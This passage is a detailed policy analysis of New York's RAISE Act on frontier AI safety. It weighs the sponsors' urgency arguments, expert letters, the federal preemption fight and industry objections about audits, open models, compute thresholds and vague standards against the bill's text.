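Bores and Gounardes relied mainly on Anthropic for their claim that time was short. In *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, the company urged governments to take action on AI policy within eighteen months. The sponsors wrote that Anthropic had called on governments "to implement AI regulation by April 2026 at the latest". The date is correct, but implementing regulation is a stricter demand than taking action on policy.

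Anthropic supported its deadline partly with test scores. In October 2023, its best model solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real software engineering, and a year later a newer model solved 49%. Anthropic also pointed to its earlier warning that models might pose real risks in cyberattacks and weapons within two or three years. The eighteen-month deadline is a judgement, and the post includes no calculation that derives it from the scores.

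The sponsors also quoted Anthropic as writing that "urgency may demand it is instead developed by individual states." They left out the beginning of the sentence, where Anthropic wrote that the rules would ideally be federal. The omission makes the company seem keener on state laws than it was. However, Anthropic did accept them as a fallback, which is enough to support the sponsors' argument.

California and New York both acted within the eighteen months. Newsom signed SB 53 eleven months after Anthropic's post, and Hochul signed the chapter amendment about a month before the period ended. Congress passed no equivalent law in that time, so the sponsors were right about the pace of federal legislation.

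Their other sources on urgency were weaker. The op-ed cites a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories, whom the op-ed describes as "over 1,000 tech leaders", included many academics. No pause took place, and two years later companies were selling much more powerful systems without a catastrophe. The letter shows that many informed people were worried in 2023, but it is little evidence that they were right.

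After the bill passed, Gounardes and Bores cited OpenAI's chief executive in *Sam Altman is Right* as another industry figure whose warnings supported their case. They described a "growing consensus among experts" that the time for addressing severe risks might soon run out. As support, they quoted one recent report's cautious warning that the opportunity for effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely," which is not enough to show a consensus.

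### Promises and competition

Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* reported in May 2025 that Bores had answered industry critics by saying that major companies had voluntarily committed to many of the bill's requirements under the Biden administration. This second premise is largely correct. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds.

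That last promise resembles the June bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but the Seoul commitments let companies choose the thresholds. Under the bill, a court could have found a risk unreasonable even if a company had judged it acceptable. The Seoul commitments also had no fines and no 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to a government. The op-ed's claim that the bill put existing promises into law is therefore right about the companies' plans, but not about the enforcement.

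The third premise explains why promises were not enough. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores argued that no company wants its models to cause harm, but that a race to market "punishes them for being reasonable." He accused the companies of failing to meet their commitments and of undercutting each other on safety. The May op-ed similarly accuses some companies of already starting to cut corners, but names none and gives no example.

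There were examples of companies falling behind on their safety commitments. After promising a safety plan in Seoul, xAI published a draft in February 2025 but missed its own May deadline for the final version. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety document for it. These cases do not show that competition was the reason, since a company might also be disorganised or not care much about the paperwork.

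OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework better supports the sponsors' explanation, because it shows that a leading company's precautions might depend on what its competitors did. The revision allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included announcing the change publicly.

If competition is the problem, a law helps only if it stops companies from gaining an advantage by being careless. The duty to write a plan would have done little to stop this, because a company in a hurry could have written an undemanding plan and followed it. The ban on unreasonable risk set a real minimum standard, and an outside audit would have made a weak plan harder to hide. By the sponsors' own reasoning, the audit was therefore one of the most valuable parts of the bill, but they gave it up within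 weeks of the op-ed.

In September 2026, four months before the amended law was due to take effect, Bores and Gounardes joined Illinois state representative Daniel Didech in calling on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and Didech 2026). They presented it as an addition to government action, saying AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. This seems at odds with the view that companies will not keep voluntary promises. But the lawmakers also wanted third parties to be able to verify the agreement, which would let each company see whether its rivals were complying.

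### The proposed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to their budget bill that would have blocked states from regulating AI models for ten years. Federal law overrides state law, and the March version of the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, stated that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. If the provision had passed in its original form, the New York bill would have had almost no effect.

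On 12 May, Gounardes and Bores (2025) replied in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* that AI changes too quickly for anyone to declare it safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade. They called the proposal a "10-year regulatory vacuum" and described it as "abdication" rather than innovation.

The sponsors' word "vacuum" was an overstatement, because the House provision left room for general laws that treat AI like any other technology, and Congress could still have passed its own rules. But their description was close to the truth for safeguards written specifically for AI, since there was no federal safety law for frontier models and the provision would not have created one.

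Gounardes then joined more than 50 other New York legislators in a letter asking the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to remove the provision. They sent it on 15 May, after the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the ban, according to the New York State Senate (2025). Pluribus News reported that Democratic legislators also cited the possible ban in their push to pass a package of AI bills, including the RAISE Act, before the session ended on 12 June.

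The House version of the proposal would have blocked state AI laws completely, while the Senate version would have denied a pool of federal money to states that passed them, according to Fisher Phillips. On 1 July 2025, less than three weeks after the RAISE Act passed in Albany, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal.

The vote saved New York's bill from that threat, but it did not settle whether states should regulate AI, because senators could object to a ten-year ban without wanting 50 different safety laws. While the bill was waiting for Hochul's signature, Gounardes and Bores had to argue for state laws again in *Trump’s Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway*.

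### Seatbelts, building codes and cybersecurity

The sponsors concluded that New York should set a minimum standard, and they usually explained why by comparing AI with other dangerous products. In his statement on 12 June, Gounardes asked whether parents would let their child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags. If not, he asked, why let the child use "an incredibly powerful AI without basic safeguards in place?" TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes another version in which the car had no brakes.

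The comparison is fair as far as responsibility goes. People expect a carmaker to deal with foreseeable dangers before it sells a car, and few would accept a promise to do so in place of a legal duty. But seatbelts and airbags are specific devices that federal rules require, and engineers have used crash tests and data from millions of real accidents to measure how well they work. The June bill required no specific device, partly because nobody knew which safeguards would reliably prevent an AI catastrophe. It was more like a law that requires carmakers to write and publish a safety plan and bars them from selling unreasonably dangerous cars.

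The example of a child in a car also suggests a danger to the user, but the bill addressed mass casualties and enormous financial losses, where most of the people at risk would never have used the model. A chemical plant would have been a closer comparison, since its neighbours bear much of the danger.

In a December 2025 op-ed urging Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, Bores (2025) and a co-author wrote that the bill was to AI "what asbestos and lead inspections are to construction". The comparison would have suited the March version, which required an annual audit, but the June version did not provide for an inspector.

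Bores made a better comparison in his article on the race to the bottom, where he wrote that New York had already dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity through minimum standards and transparency. He was probably thinking of the state's 2017 rules for banks and insurers, which require a company to keep a written security programme suited to its own risks, make a senior person responsible for it, and notify the state of serious incidents within 72 hours. The June bill had much the same structure. But cyberattacks on banks are frequent enough for regulators to learn from them what a reasonable programme looks like, and they would have had no such record for AI disasters.

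The bill's coverage also affected how low the minimum was. Bores and Gounardes wrote in May that the bill applied only to companies that spend "hundreds of millions of dollars annually" on the most advanced systems, and that it placed no burden on any startup or academic. The text was broader, since the $100 million threshold counted total spending over any number of years and a startup with no revenue could exceed it. Their claim was true of nearly all startups and academics, but the few exceptions included some of the best-funded young companies in the industry.

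The sponsors also claimed that 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill. That much support could reassure a legislator about voting for it, but it is not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is or whether the bill would prevent one.

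## Which researchers weighed in, and what did they say?

The reports that Bores and Gounardes cited were about AI in general. Researchers commented on the RAISE Act itself in letters, op-eds, blog posts and interviews. The best-known statement of support is a letter from nearly 40 AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which the Brooklyn Eagle reported on around July 2025. The Legislature had already voted by then, so the coverage could influence only Hochul's decision.

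Much of what researchers published about the bill before 12 June was cautious or critical. In January 2025, two policy researchers raised doubts about an unpublished draft. In May, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, signed a coalition letter against the bill as an individual, alongside groups whose campaign the R Street Institute published (2025). Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute published an argument against it on 11 June, the day before the vote. Hinton and Bengio's support was probably public by then, since TechCrunch named both among the bill's champions in its report on the vote, published the next day.

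### The experts' letter

Hinton, of the University of Toronto, and Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, helped develop the methods behind today's AI models. Neither worked for a company the bill would have regulated. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun of New York University, and journalists often call the three the "godfathers of AI".

The sponsors drew on that reputation. In a statement on 31 July, Gounardes listed "the literal godfathers of AI" among those warning about cyberattacks, bioweapons and financial crime (*Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, 2025). But the three do not agree. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had opposed SB 1047 and thinks fears of an AI catastrophe are greatly exaggerated.

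The experts' letter described the bill as a light approach to regulation. This is fair for most of the June bill, under which companies would have written their own safety plans, chosen their own tests and released models without permission. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, grouped the RAISE Act with SB 53 and a Michigan bill. It found that states were paying more attention to transparency and less to liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

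Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, came to a similar view after going through the June bill clause by clause. He thought the bill was "bending over backwards" to avoid imposing substantial costs. He wrote that most of the affected companies already published safety plans and would only have to add the tests they intended to run. He also drafted a two-sentence incident report to show how little one would need to include.

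Zvi supported the bill strongly but considered it too weak. The fines would not grow with the damage, so a company whose model caused billions of dollars in losses would face the same maximum as one that had filed a poor plan. He expected most of the benefit to come from publishing the plans, because outsiders could criticise them and press for better ones. That would have worked less well for test results, which the June bill required companies to keep but not to publish.

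His reading of "deploying" a model was also too generous to the companies. He took it to mean giving an outside party access to the model, but the bill's definition also covered much of a company's own use.

"Light" is a less accurate description of the ban on unreasonable risk. Writing a plan costs a large developer very little, but the ban could have forced a company to keep a model off the market after spending a billion dollars on it. How heavy a burden this would be depends on how often courts would find a model's risk unreasonable, which nobody could know in 2025.

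A year earlier, Hinton and Bengio had supported a stricter bill in similar terms. On 7 August 2024, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They pointed out that it had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get an agency's permission before training a model. SB 1047 did require outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. New York's June bill required neither, so it fell below the minimum they had set in 2024.

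Researchers who supported the RAISE Act may have decided, after Newsom's veto, that a weak law was better than none, so their support is poor evidence that they considered the act sufficient.

### What the signatures show

A letter like this shows that some of the most accomplished people in the field take catastrophic risk seriously and were willing to put their names to a particular bill. It is a good answer to the claim that only people who don't understand the technology want to regulate it.

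The supporters' letter is weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believe, because its nearly 40 signers are a tiny share of the field and chose to sign. The same would be true of a letter from as many opponents. Learning what the field thinks would require surveying a representative sample of researchers about the bill's provisions.

The letter also overlaps with the sponsors' other evidence, because Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report*, which they cited repeatedly. A legislator who counted the report and the letter as two independent warnings would have counted Bengio twice. The report is the better evidence about risk because it is a broad review of research, while the letter added an opinion about the bill.

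Hinton and Bengio have also endorsed more than one way to regulate AI. They and colleagues wrote a letter supporting SB 813, a California bill that would have had private bodies certify AI developers, and called that approach the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". It is quite different from New York's, which relied on companies' own plans and the attorney general. A person can reasonably support both, but legislators can't tell from a signature which one the signatory would choose.

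The affiliations listed in the SB 813 letter show that its signatories have different kinds of expertise. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley are computer scientists. Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard, and Gillian Hadfield studies law and economics. Samuel Hammond works at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, and Kay Firth-Butterfield works at an advisory firm. Computer scientists are well placed to judge whether a model might soon help someone make a weapon, while legal scholars like Lessig and Hadfield are well placed to judge whether "unreasonable risk" is a workable legal standard. Neither group is particularly suited to estimating what compliance would cost.

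### Was the bill aimed at the right risks?

Kate Brennan, associate director of the AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, thought the bill was too narrow. In January 2025 she told MIT Technology Review that her institute was "broadly supportive" of efforts to hold large models accountable, but she argued that defining critical harm only as catastrophe overlooked the harm AI was already causing. She mentioned surveillance of workers, injuries caused by software that sets the pace of work, and the strain that data centres put on local power grids.

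Bores answered that he had other bills for present harms and that this one was about models "on the edge of what we can build and what we understand". Brennan's objection is therefore mainly about priorities. A narrow bill does not prevent a legislature from passing others, but legislators have limited time and a well-publicised bill takes up much of it. Brennan also correctly predicted "a massive lobbying reaction" to even the lightest regulation.

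In the same article, Scott Kohler of the Carnegie Endowment, who had followed SB 1047, took no position on the draft. He said future debate would benefit from more clarity about how severe, likely and imminent the harms were. The sponsors did little to clarify this when they later argued for the bill.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, accepted the bill's goal but thought it regulated the wrong thing. The first of his two arguments was that the danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons lies in access to the materials rather than in AI. Materials are a bottleneck, and controlling them would help even without AI. But an attacker also needs knowledge, so a government can sensibly try to limit both. The argument also leaves out the other half of the bill's definition of critical harm, which covers a model committing serious crimes with no meaningful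 human involvement. Such a model could break into a bank's computers, for example, without any dangerous materials.

Rinehart's second argument was that making a model safe does little to stop someone determined to misuse it. He quoted Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that even "safe" models "can easily be used for malicious purposes." They were writing about AI models in general, not the New York bill. Rinehart added that leading companies already relied on protections outside the model, such as filters that block harmful answers and systems that monitor use.

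The June bill would have let a company count those protections, because it required "reasonable protections" against critical harm without specifying that they be inside the model. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters.

The two sides could agree that nobody knows how to make such a model resistant to misuse. Rinehart would conclude that the law should focus on materials and on the people who misuse AI, while a supporter of the ban would say that developers should not release a model that is dangerous enough if they cannot secure it. They disagree about how dangerous models will become and how much the public would lose if some were held back.

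### How much would compliance cost?

Rinehart also asked several leading AI models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He took the wide range as a sign that the law's effects were unpredictable, though it may only show that chatbots are inconsistent at this kind of estimate.

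If the figures are roughly right, they help the bill's supporters. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the highest estimate equals the work of less than one and a half employees. At $200 an hour, that work would cost $562,000, or under 0.6% of the $100 million that a company had to spend on compute before the bill applied to it. The estimate leaves out what a company would lose by delaying or withholding a model, which could be far more.

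Rinehart also objected that some requirements overlapped. He asked why a company with working safety protocols should have to keep test records for five years. If something went wrong, the records would let investigators check whether the protocols had been working. He also asked why a model that had passed an independent audit should have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness. The audit in the March print covered compliance, so it would not have settled whether a particular model was safe to release.

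### Universities and open models

Cameron D. Miller, an associate professor of management at Syracuse University, opposed the bill out of concern for academic research. In *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, published in amNewYork while Hochul was considering the bill, he wrote that it could disrupt partnerships between universities and AI companies. He cited a collaboration in which Google DeepMind and Yale had found a possible route to new cancer therapies.

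The bill would have done little to hinder such a partnership. Google would have had the same duties for its frontier models whether or not it worked with Yale, and Yale would not have become a large developer by using one of them. Miller also warned of delays while models "await government approval", but the June bill did not require approval from anyone.

Miller was right that the limits of the academic research exemption were unclear, since it might not have covered a joint project that led to a commercial product. This would have mattered only to a university that trained its own frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute, which few could afford. But Miller was also worried about Empire AI, the state-backed computing consortium that New York universities share, which the amended law exempts.

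His concern about open models was more serious. He feared that developers would restrict access to these models if they could be held liable for how other people used them. Even with the June bill's limits on responsibility for misuse, a cautious company might have decided that a restricted release was safer than arguing in court about what was probable. Researchers would have been among those harmed, because they use open models to study how AI works. The AI Alliance (2025), an association that promotes open AI and said it spoke for "academic experts" among others, raised similar concerns with legislative leaders two days before the vote.

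### Old versions of the bill

Some of this debate was about provisions that were no longer in the bill. Rinehart's article of 11 June lists third-party audits, whistleblower protection and fines of 5% and 15% of compute costs. These were all in the March print but had been dropped from the "B" prints, which appeared two days before his article. His objection that the audit and the reasonableness standard overlapped was therefore already out of date.

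The coalition letter that Chilson signed cites "annual independent audits" by section number, according to the R Street Institute. The letter dates from May, when the audit requirement was probably still in the bill.

It was easy to read an outdated version of the bill by mistake. When Zvi's post appeared on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader could not find the $5 million minimum for distilled models in the definition Zvi had quoted. Another reader explained that the latest version was A6453-B, but that the full-text download link on the State Senate's website opened the first version.

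The same caution applies to the experts' letter. Anyone who signed it because they valued annual audits was endorsing a safeguard that the June bill did not contain. Only an annual review remained, which the company would have carried out itself. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), a law firm's summary, correctly describes this as a review of the safety and security protocol.

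### Did the Legislature hold a hearing?

Neither chamber appears to have held a public hearing on the RAISE Act. The State Senate's page for the Internet and Technology Committee, which handled the Senate bill, lists AI hearings for October 2025 and January 2026 but none for spring 2025. After the vote, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that there had been no hearing and said the bill had been "rushed".

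Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* replied that it had been covering the bill since January. Zvi called the complaint a non sequitur, because the bill had followed the normal procedure, which in New York does not include public hearings. He was right about the usual practice, since committees in Albany usually vote without testimony, whereas California committees routinely hear witnesses for and against a bill first. The Chamber had a better case about the final text, which was public for only three days before both houses passed it.

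A separate bill, the New York AI Act, did get a hearing, and the New York State Senate (2026) has published a report on that hearing. Six panels of witnesses discussed how AI was changing workplaces, business and government services, and the report records each witness's feedback so that the sponsors can use it to adjust the bill.

Legislators also heard testimony about AI at other hearings. City & State New York (2023) reported on a joint Assembly hearing about AI and work, held more than a year before the RAISE Act was introduced. At a hearing on the same subject, Bores said that people should be both excited about AI and afraid of it, according to WENY's *Artificial intelligence impacts on workplaces in New York*. The New York State Senate planned a hearing for 16 October on high-risk uses of AI and audits for bias, but postponed it (*POSTPONED-Public Hearing*, 2025). In December 2025,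 as Hochul was deciding on the RAISE Act, two Assembly committees scheduled a hearing on how insurers use AI to set prices.

These were mostly the kinds of harm Brennan had wanted legislators to look at. The Legislature took expert testimony on AI at work and in insurance, but passed its main bill on catastrophic risk without expert testimony.

Private consultation and written statements took the place of a hearing on the RAISE Act. Bores told Tech Brew that he had "worked really closely with a lot of people in industry" on the details, and the major developers had seen a draft about seven months before the public did. Other groups sent memos and letters, and researchers wrote op-eds. Bores probably got more detailed comments this way than he would have from a few minutes of testimony by each witness. Companies may also be more candid about a draft when their competitors are not listening.

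But legislators not involved in the drafting could not question anyone, and people who disagreed did not have to answer each other. At a hearing, a member could have asked Rinehart why he objected to an audit that was no longer in the bill, or asked one of the letter's signatories what would make a risk unreasonable. A hearing would not have guaranteed a balanced set of experts, since committees choose their witnesses. The New York State Legislature's *Public Hearing Calendar* (2025) lists oral testimony at the insurance hearing as "by invitation only".

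A hearing in May would have been especially useful on the audit. People who test AI models for a living could have told legislators whether an outside auditor could check a developer's compliance and how much the audit would cost. Instead, legislators voted without hearing any expert explain in public what the bill would lose without the audit.

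## What did industry critics object to, and do the objections fit the text?

With no hearing at which to testify, the bill's opponents argued against it in letters, memos and press statements. Legislators could have read five of these before they voted on 12 June 2025:

- 12 May: a letter to the leaders of both chambers from eight trade associations and think tanks, plus Neil Chilson, in the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025)
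- 29 May: a letter from about 30 investors in New York startups, in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025)
- 3 June: an article by a legal scholar, Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*
- Early June: a memo from the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz, as described in Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*
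- 10 June: a letter to legislative leaders, the AI Alliance's *Statement in Opposition to NY RAISE Act* (2025)

Critics who wrote after the vote were trying to persuade Hochul. On 17 June, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked her to veto the bill in *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (Hedger, 2025). The Computer & Communications Industry Association did the same that day (CCIA, 2025). The Chamber of Progress told her that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency", according to Transformer. All three groups had signed the 12 May letter, so legislators had already heard from them.

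### The audit and the percentage fines

Two of the early complaints no longer applied to the bill that passed. The investors' most specific objection was to the annual outside audit. They wrote that there were hardly any qualified auditors, so audits would delay new models and give an unproven profession great power over product development. Frazier also expected a shortage of auditors, and added that a developer might need a separate one for each state if other states passed similar laws and their courts interpreted them differently.

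The investors asked the Legislature to reconsider the audit, and the final version of the bill, printed eleven days later, did not contain it. The coalition behind the 12 May letter had objected to fines based on a company's spending on compute, and the final version used fixed maximums instead. The timing does not prove that either letter caused a change, since Bores was also receiving private comments, but the letters identify some of the people asking for weaker terms.

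Other critics kept objecting to provisions that were no longer in the bill. CCIA told Hochul that the bill would take away the legal protections developers use to manage the risk of misuse. The March version voided contracts that shifted liability to users, but the June bill had no such clause. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, repeated the complaint in *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, a post on CCIA's blog, the Disruptive Competition Project. He also criticised the bill for requiring audits.

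### Can developers foresee misuse?

Nearly every critic objected to holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer sees few of them. Ebers argued that the law should place duties on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. That might be a company that adapts a model, builds it into a product or disables its safety features. The June bill gave such a company no duties unless it was a large developer itself, whereas the European Union's AI Act divides duties among several kinds of company.

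Hedger compared AI developers to a carmaker whose customer speeds and a software company whose customer types a fraudulent letter. Neither example involves harm on the scale the bill addressed, which was 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even harm on that scale would have counted as the result of a developer's activities only if it passed the bill's three-part test, which covered both foreseeability and reasonable precautions. Similarly, American courts can already hold a carmaker liable when a defective design makes the injuries in a crash worse, even if the driver caused the crash.

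The text published by the New York State Senate also let a developer argue in court that another person, company or factor was responsible. The bill's fines were for breaking its rules, and it gave victims no new right to sue, so the AI Alliance was wrong to say it imposed liability for downstream harms. A victim who sued for negligence under existing law could still have cited a broken rule as evidence of carelessness.

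The critics' objection about forecasting fit the text better. The bill required developers to describe in their protocols how they would test whether someone could misuse or modify a model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, replied that this meant looking for a few extreme dangers, and pointed out that risk assessments for cars, drugs and aircraft never find every possible problem either. That is a good answer to the claim that developers would have had to foresee everything, but it does not answer Ebers, because a developer can test thoroughly and still have no control over a company that later removes the safeguards.

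Many critics wanted the law to punish misuse instead of regulating development. Matt Perault, the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, made this case to Nathan Labenz in mid-2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. He compared AI development to biological research, where society lets scientists study dangerous viruses because the benefits are large. Labenz answered that if Covid came from a laboratory, a fine would be a poor response to more than 10 million deaths. Punishment also does little to deter someone who expects to die in an attack, and it cannot deter a model that acts on its own.

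### Would the bill have banned large open models?

The AI Alliance predicted that the bill would amount to "a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York because a developer cannot promise to prevent misuse of weights that anyone can download.

Encode replied that nothing in the bill was incompatible with open models. The bill's security requirements covered only models within the developer's control, so a company would not have had to guard weights it had given away. The text supports this, and it lists the "inadvertent release" of weights, but not a deliberate release, as a possible safety incident.

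Encode's reply did not address the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk, and that ban was a real problem for open releases. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and either model could help a novice make a nerve agent if someone removed its safeguards. One company offers its model only through its own website, where it can filter answers, close suspicious accounts and withdraw the model. The other publishes the weights, so anyone can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the company can never recall it. A court could have found that only the second release created an unreasonable risk.

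The ban would therefore have limited how dangerous an open model could be. In June 2025, it would probably have affected few models, if any. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, then its biggest open release, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than 40% of the bill's threshold. But the ban would have covered more open models as companies trained larger ones, and it was unclear where a court would set the limit.

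A developer could have argued that its release added little risk because equally capable weights were already online. The bill's wording allowed this argument, since the prohibition on deployment concerned the risk that deploying the model "would create". But the company would have been making the argument after an irreversible release, with a fine of up to $10 million at stake, so a cautious legal department might have advised against releasing the model. The AI Alliance was right that the bill put open developers at a disadvantage, but it exaggerated in calling the bill a ban.

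Supporters of the bill could accept that disadvantage, because a company that cannot secure a sufficiently dangerous model should not publish it. They disagreed with the AI Alliance mainly about how many harmless releases the uncertainty would also prevent, and neither side had evidence on this.

The AI Alliance also expected developers to forbid New York companies from using their free models, which would leave those companies with paid or outdated ones. A licence with that restriction might not have kept a developer outside the bill, which defined deploying as making a model "foreseeably available" to others. A developer that posts weights online can foresee that New Yorkers will download them anyway.

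Hochul's rewrite removed the ban about a week after it formally took effect, so what open developers did in 2026 cannot test either prediction.

### Startups and the $5 million claim

The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page that urged Hochul to veto the bill, claimed that "every startup will eventually be covered." It argued that the $100 million threshold counted spending over a company's lifetime and included all of its research. The claim about lifetime spending is correct, because the bill set no time limit, but the claim about research is wrong, because only the final training runs of frontier models counted.

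The page also warned that the bill applied to distilled models costing "just $5 million", and the AI Alliance mentioned obligations on developers who "build AI derived from frontier models". Spending $5 million on compute would not have brought a developer under the Act, though a reader of these statements could easily conclude that it would. Cedar, the startup in the earlier example, had one $6 million distillation and was more than $94 million short of having any duties.

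Perault made a similar mistake when he told Labenz that a company could reach the threshold by building many $25 million models. Models trained from scratch at that price would not have counted. But if the company had distilled them from another firm's frontier model, the fifth would have put it over the threshold.

His argument for a revenue threshold was better. An ambitious startup can raise $100 million and spend it on one training run before it has any customers. Perault said the sponsors' reassurance that the bill would cover only a handful of companies was "the thing we fear most". If legislators assume that only five or ten companies will ever build frontier models, they may write rules that only those companies can afford, and so make the assumption true.

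Salib (2025) replied to Frazier in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that very few startups have nine-figure compute budgets, and that those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. He was right about the paperwork, which would have cost a small fraction of such a budget even on the highest estimate Rinehart collected. But a startup with only one model would have found it much harder than Google to survive a ban on releasing a model.

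The Network's June memo also listed teachers, students and organisations that help survivors of domestic violence among those who would be harmed. None of these examples fits the RAISE Act, but Route Fifty reported that the memo opposed three AI bills at once, so they may have been about the other two.

The sponsors responded to the memo mostly by criticizing its backers. Gounardes told City & State that they would not drive their children at 150 miles an hour without a seatbelt or an airbag, and that tech's biggest investors had paid for Donald Trump's campaign. Bores attacked Andreessen Horowitz for hiring Daniel Penny, who had been acquitted over a death on the New York subway. A simple explanation of the thresholds would have been more useful, since the bill's text largely supported the sponsors.

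The debate did not become more detailed after the vote. TechCrunch quoted Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, calling the RAISE Act a "stupid, stupid" state bill that would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead.

The critics got most of what they wanted on startups, because the amended law applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. After Hochul signed the bill, the American Innovators Network thanked her in its *Statement on RAISE Act* for amendments that recognised the needs of "Little Tech".

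The 12 May letter also asked why, if AI models were so dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, the research consortium. Neither the March print nor the June bill mentions Empire AI, but both exempted universities while they did academic research, which could have benefited the consortium's members. If a university's model could cause the same disaster as a company's, that would be a reason to narrow the exemption, but the exemption isn't evidence about whether the models are safe.

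### Is training compute a poor measure of risk?

The AI Alliance called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary and "a bad proxy for actual risk". As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. The group concluded that the bill had become obsolete before it came to a vote.

This was a sound criticism of the threshold, and Newsom had made a similar one when he vetoed SB 1047. Under the June bill, updating the number would have required another act of the Legislature. The bill also did not specify whether the count included later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it based on how well it did. The amended law does include them, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Neither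 version counts the compute a model uses to answer a question, although some models give better answers when they use more.

The criticism that small models can be just as dangerous as the largest ones is an argument for a broader law. If it is right, the June bill covered too few developers, but the largest models are still as dangerous as before. A broader law would have reached many of the startups that the AI Alliance wanted to protect.

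The critics also did not propose a better measure of danger that a company could apply before training a model. Perault favoured revenue, but he explained it as a measure of which companies can bear the cost of complying. The amended law uses compute to identify the models and revenue to determine which developers have the heaviest duties.

### "Reasonable" and the attorney general

Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, made the most careful argument that the bill was too vague. The bill required developers to describe "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately" reduce risk, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk. Researchers had proposed many safeguards but had not agreed on which were adequate, so state judges, who rarely receive training in AI, would have had to choose among them. Later courts might have felt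 bound by an early ruling that misunderstood the technology.

He expected companies to protect themselves by writing longer and longer test reports, which he called "accountability theatre". He also doubted that the attorney general would have enough technical staff. An understaffed office might sue the smallest covered companies, which have fewer lawyers, and leave the largest alone. He cited California's privacy agency as a warning because it had missed deadlines for writing its rules and delayed enforcing some of them.

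Salib answered that objections like these apply to almost any law. Legislators can write a precise rule, such as a speed limit, or a broad standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. A standard has advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because a precise rule might require the wrong ones. He thought Congress was unlikely to offer anything better drafted soon.

Salib was right that vagueness alone is a poor reason to reject a law. But a duty to drive carefully works partly because most judges and jurors can drive and have seen careless driving. A court applying the June bill's ban might have had to decide how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe that had never happened. The bill also gave developers no way to get an official answer before releasing a model. Frazier's objection therefore holds for the ban but is weaker for the planning duties, where a company could compare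 its plan with its rivals' published plans.

The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* went further, claiming that the attorney general would determine what counted as an unreasonable risk. She would have chosen whom to sue, but a court would have decided whether the company had broken the law. The June bill did not let her write regulations, so she could not have changed the standard by herself. The article also gets details of the bill wrong. It puts the threshold for critical harm at 100 million injured people instead of 100, and the fines at $5 million to $15 million, the range Rinehart had calculated from the March print.

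Hochul later complained in her approval memo of a similar lack of specificity. No court interpreted the ban before the chapter amendment removed it. The enforcement unit that James announced in November 2026 may ease Frazier's concern about staffing, but the amended law's duties do not begin until January.

### Jack Clark's complaints

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the bill on X in June 2025, after it had passed. In comments quoted by the Reason Foundation, he called some key definitions "overly broad/unclear". His criticism carried extra weight because Anthropic had publicly asked governments to regulate AI. Clark also wrote that Anthropic had given feedback on the bill, but he did not specify which changes it had requested.

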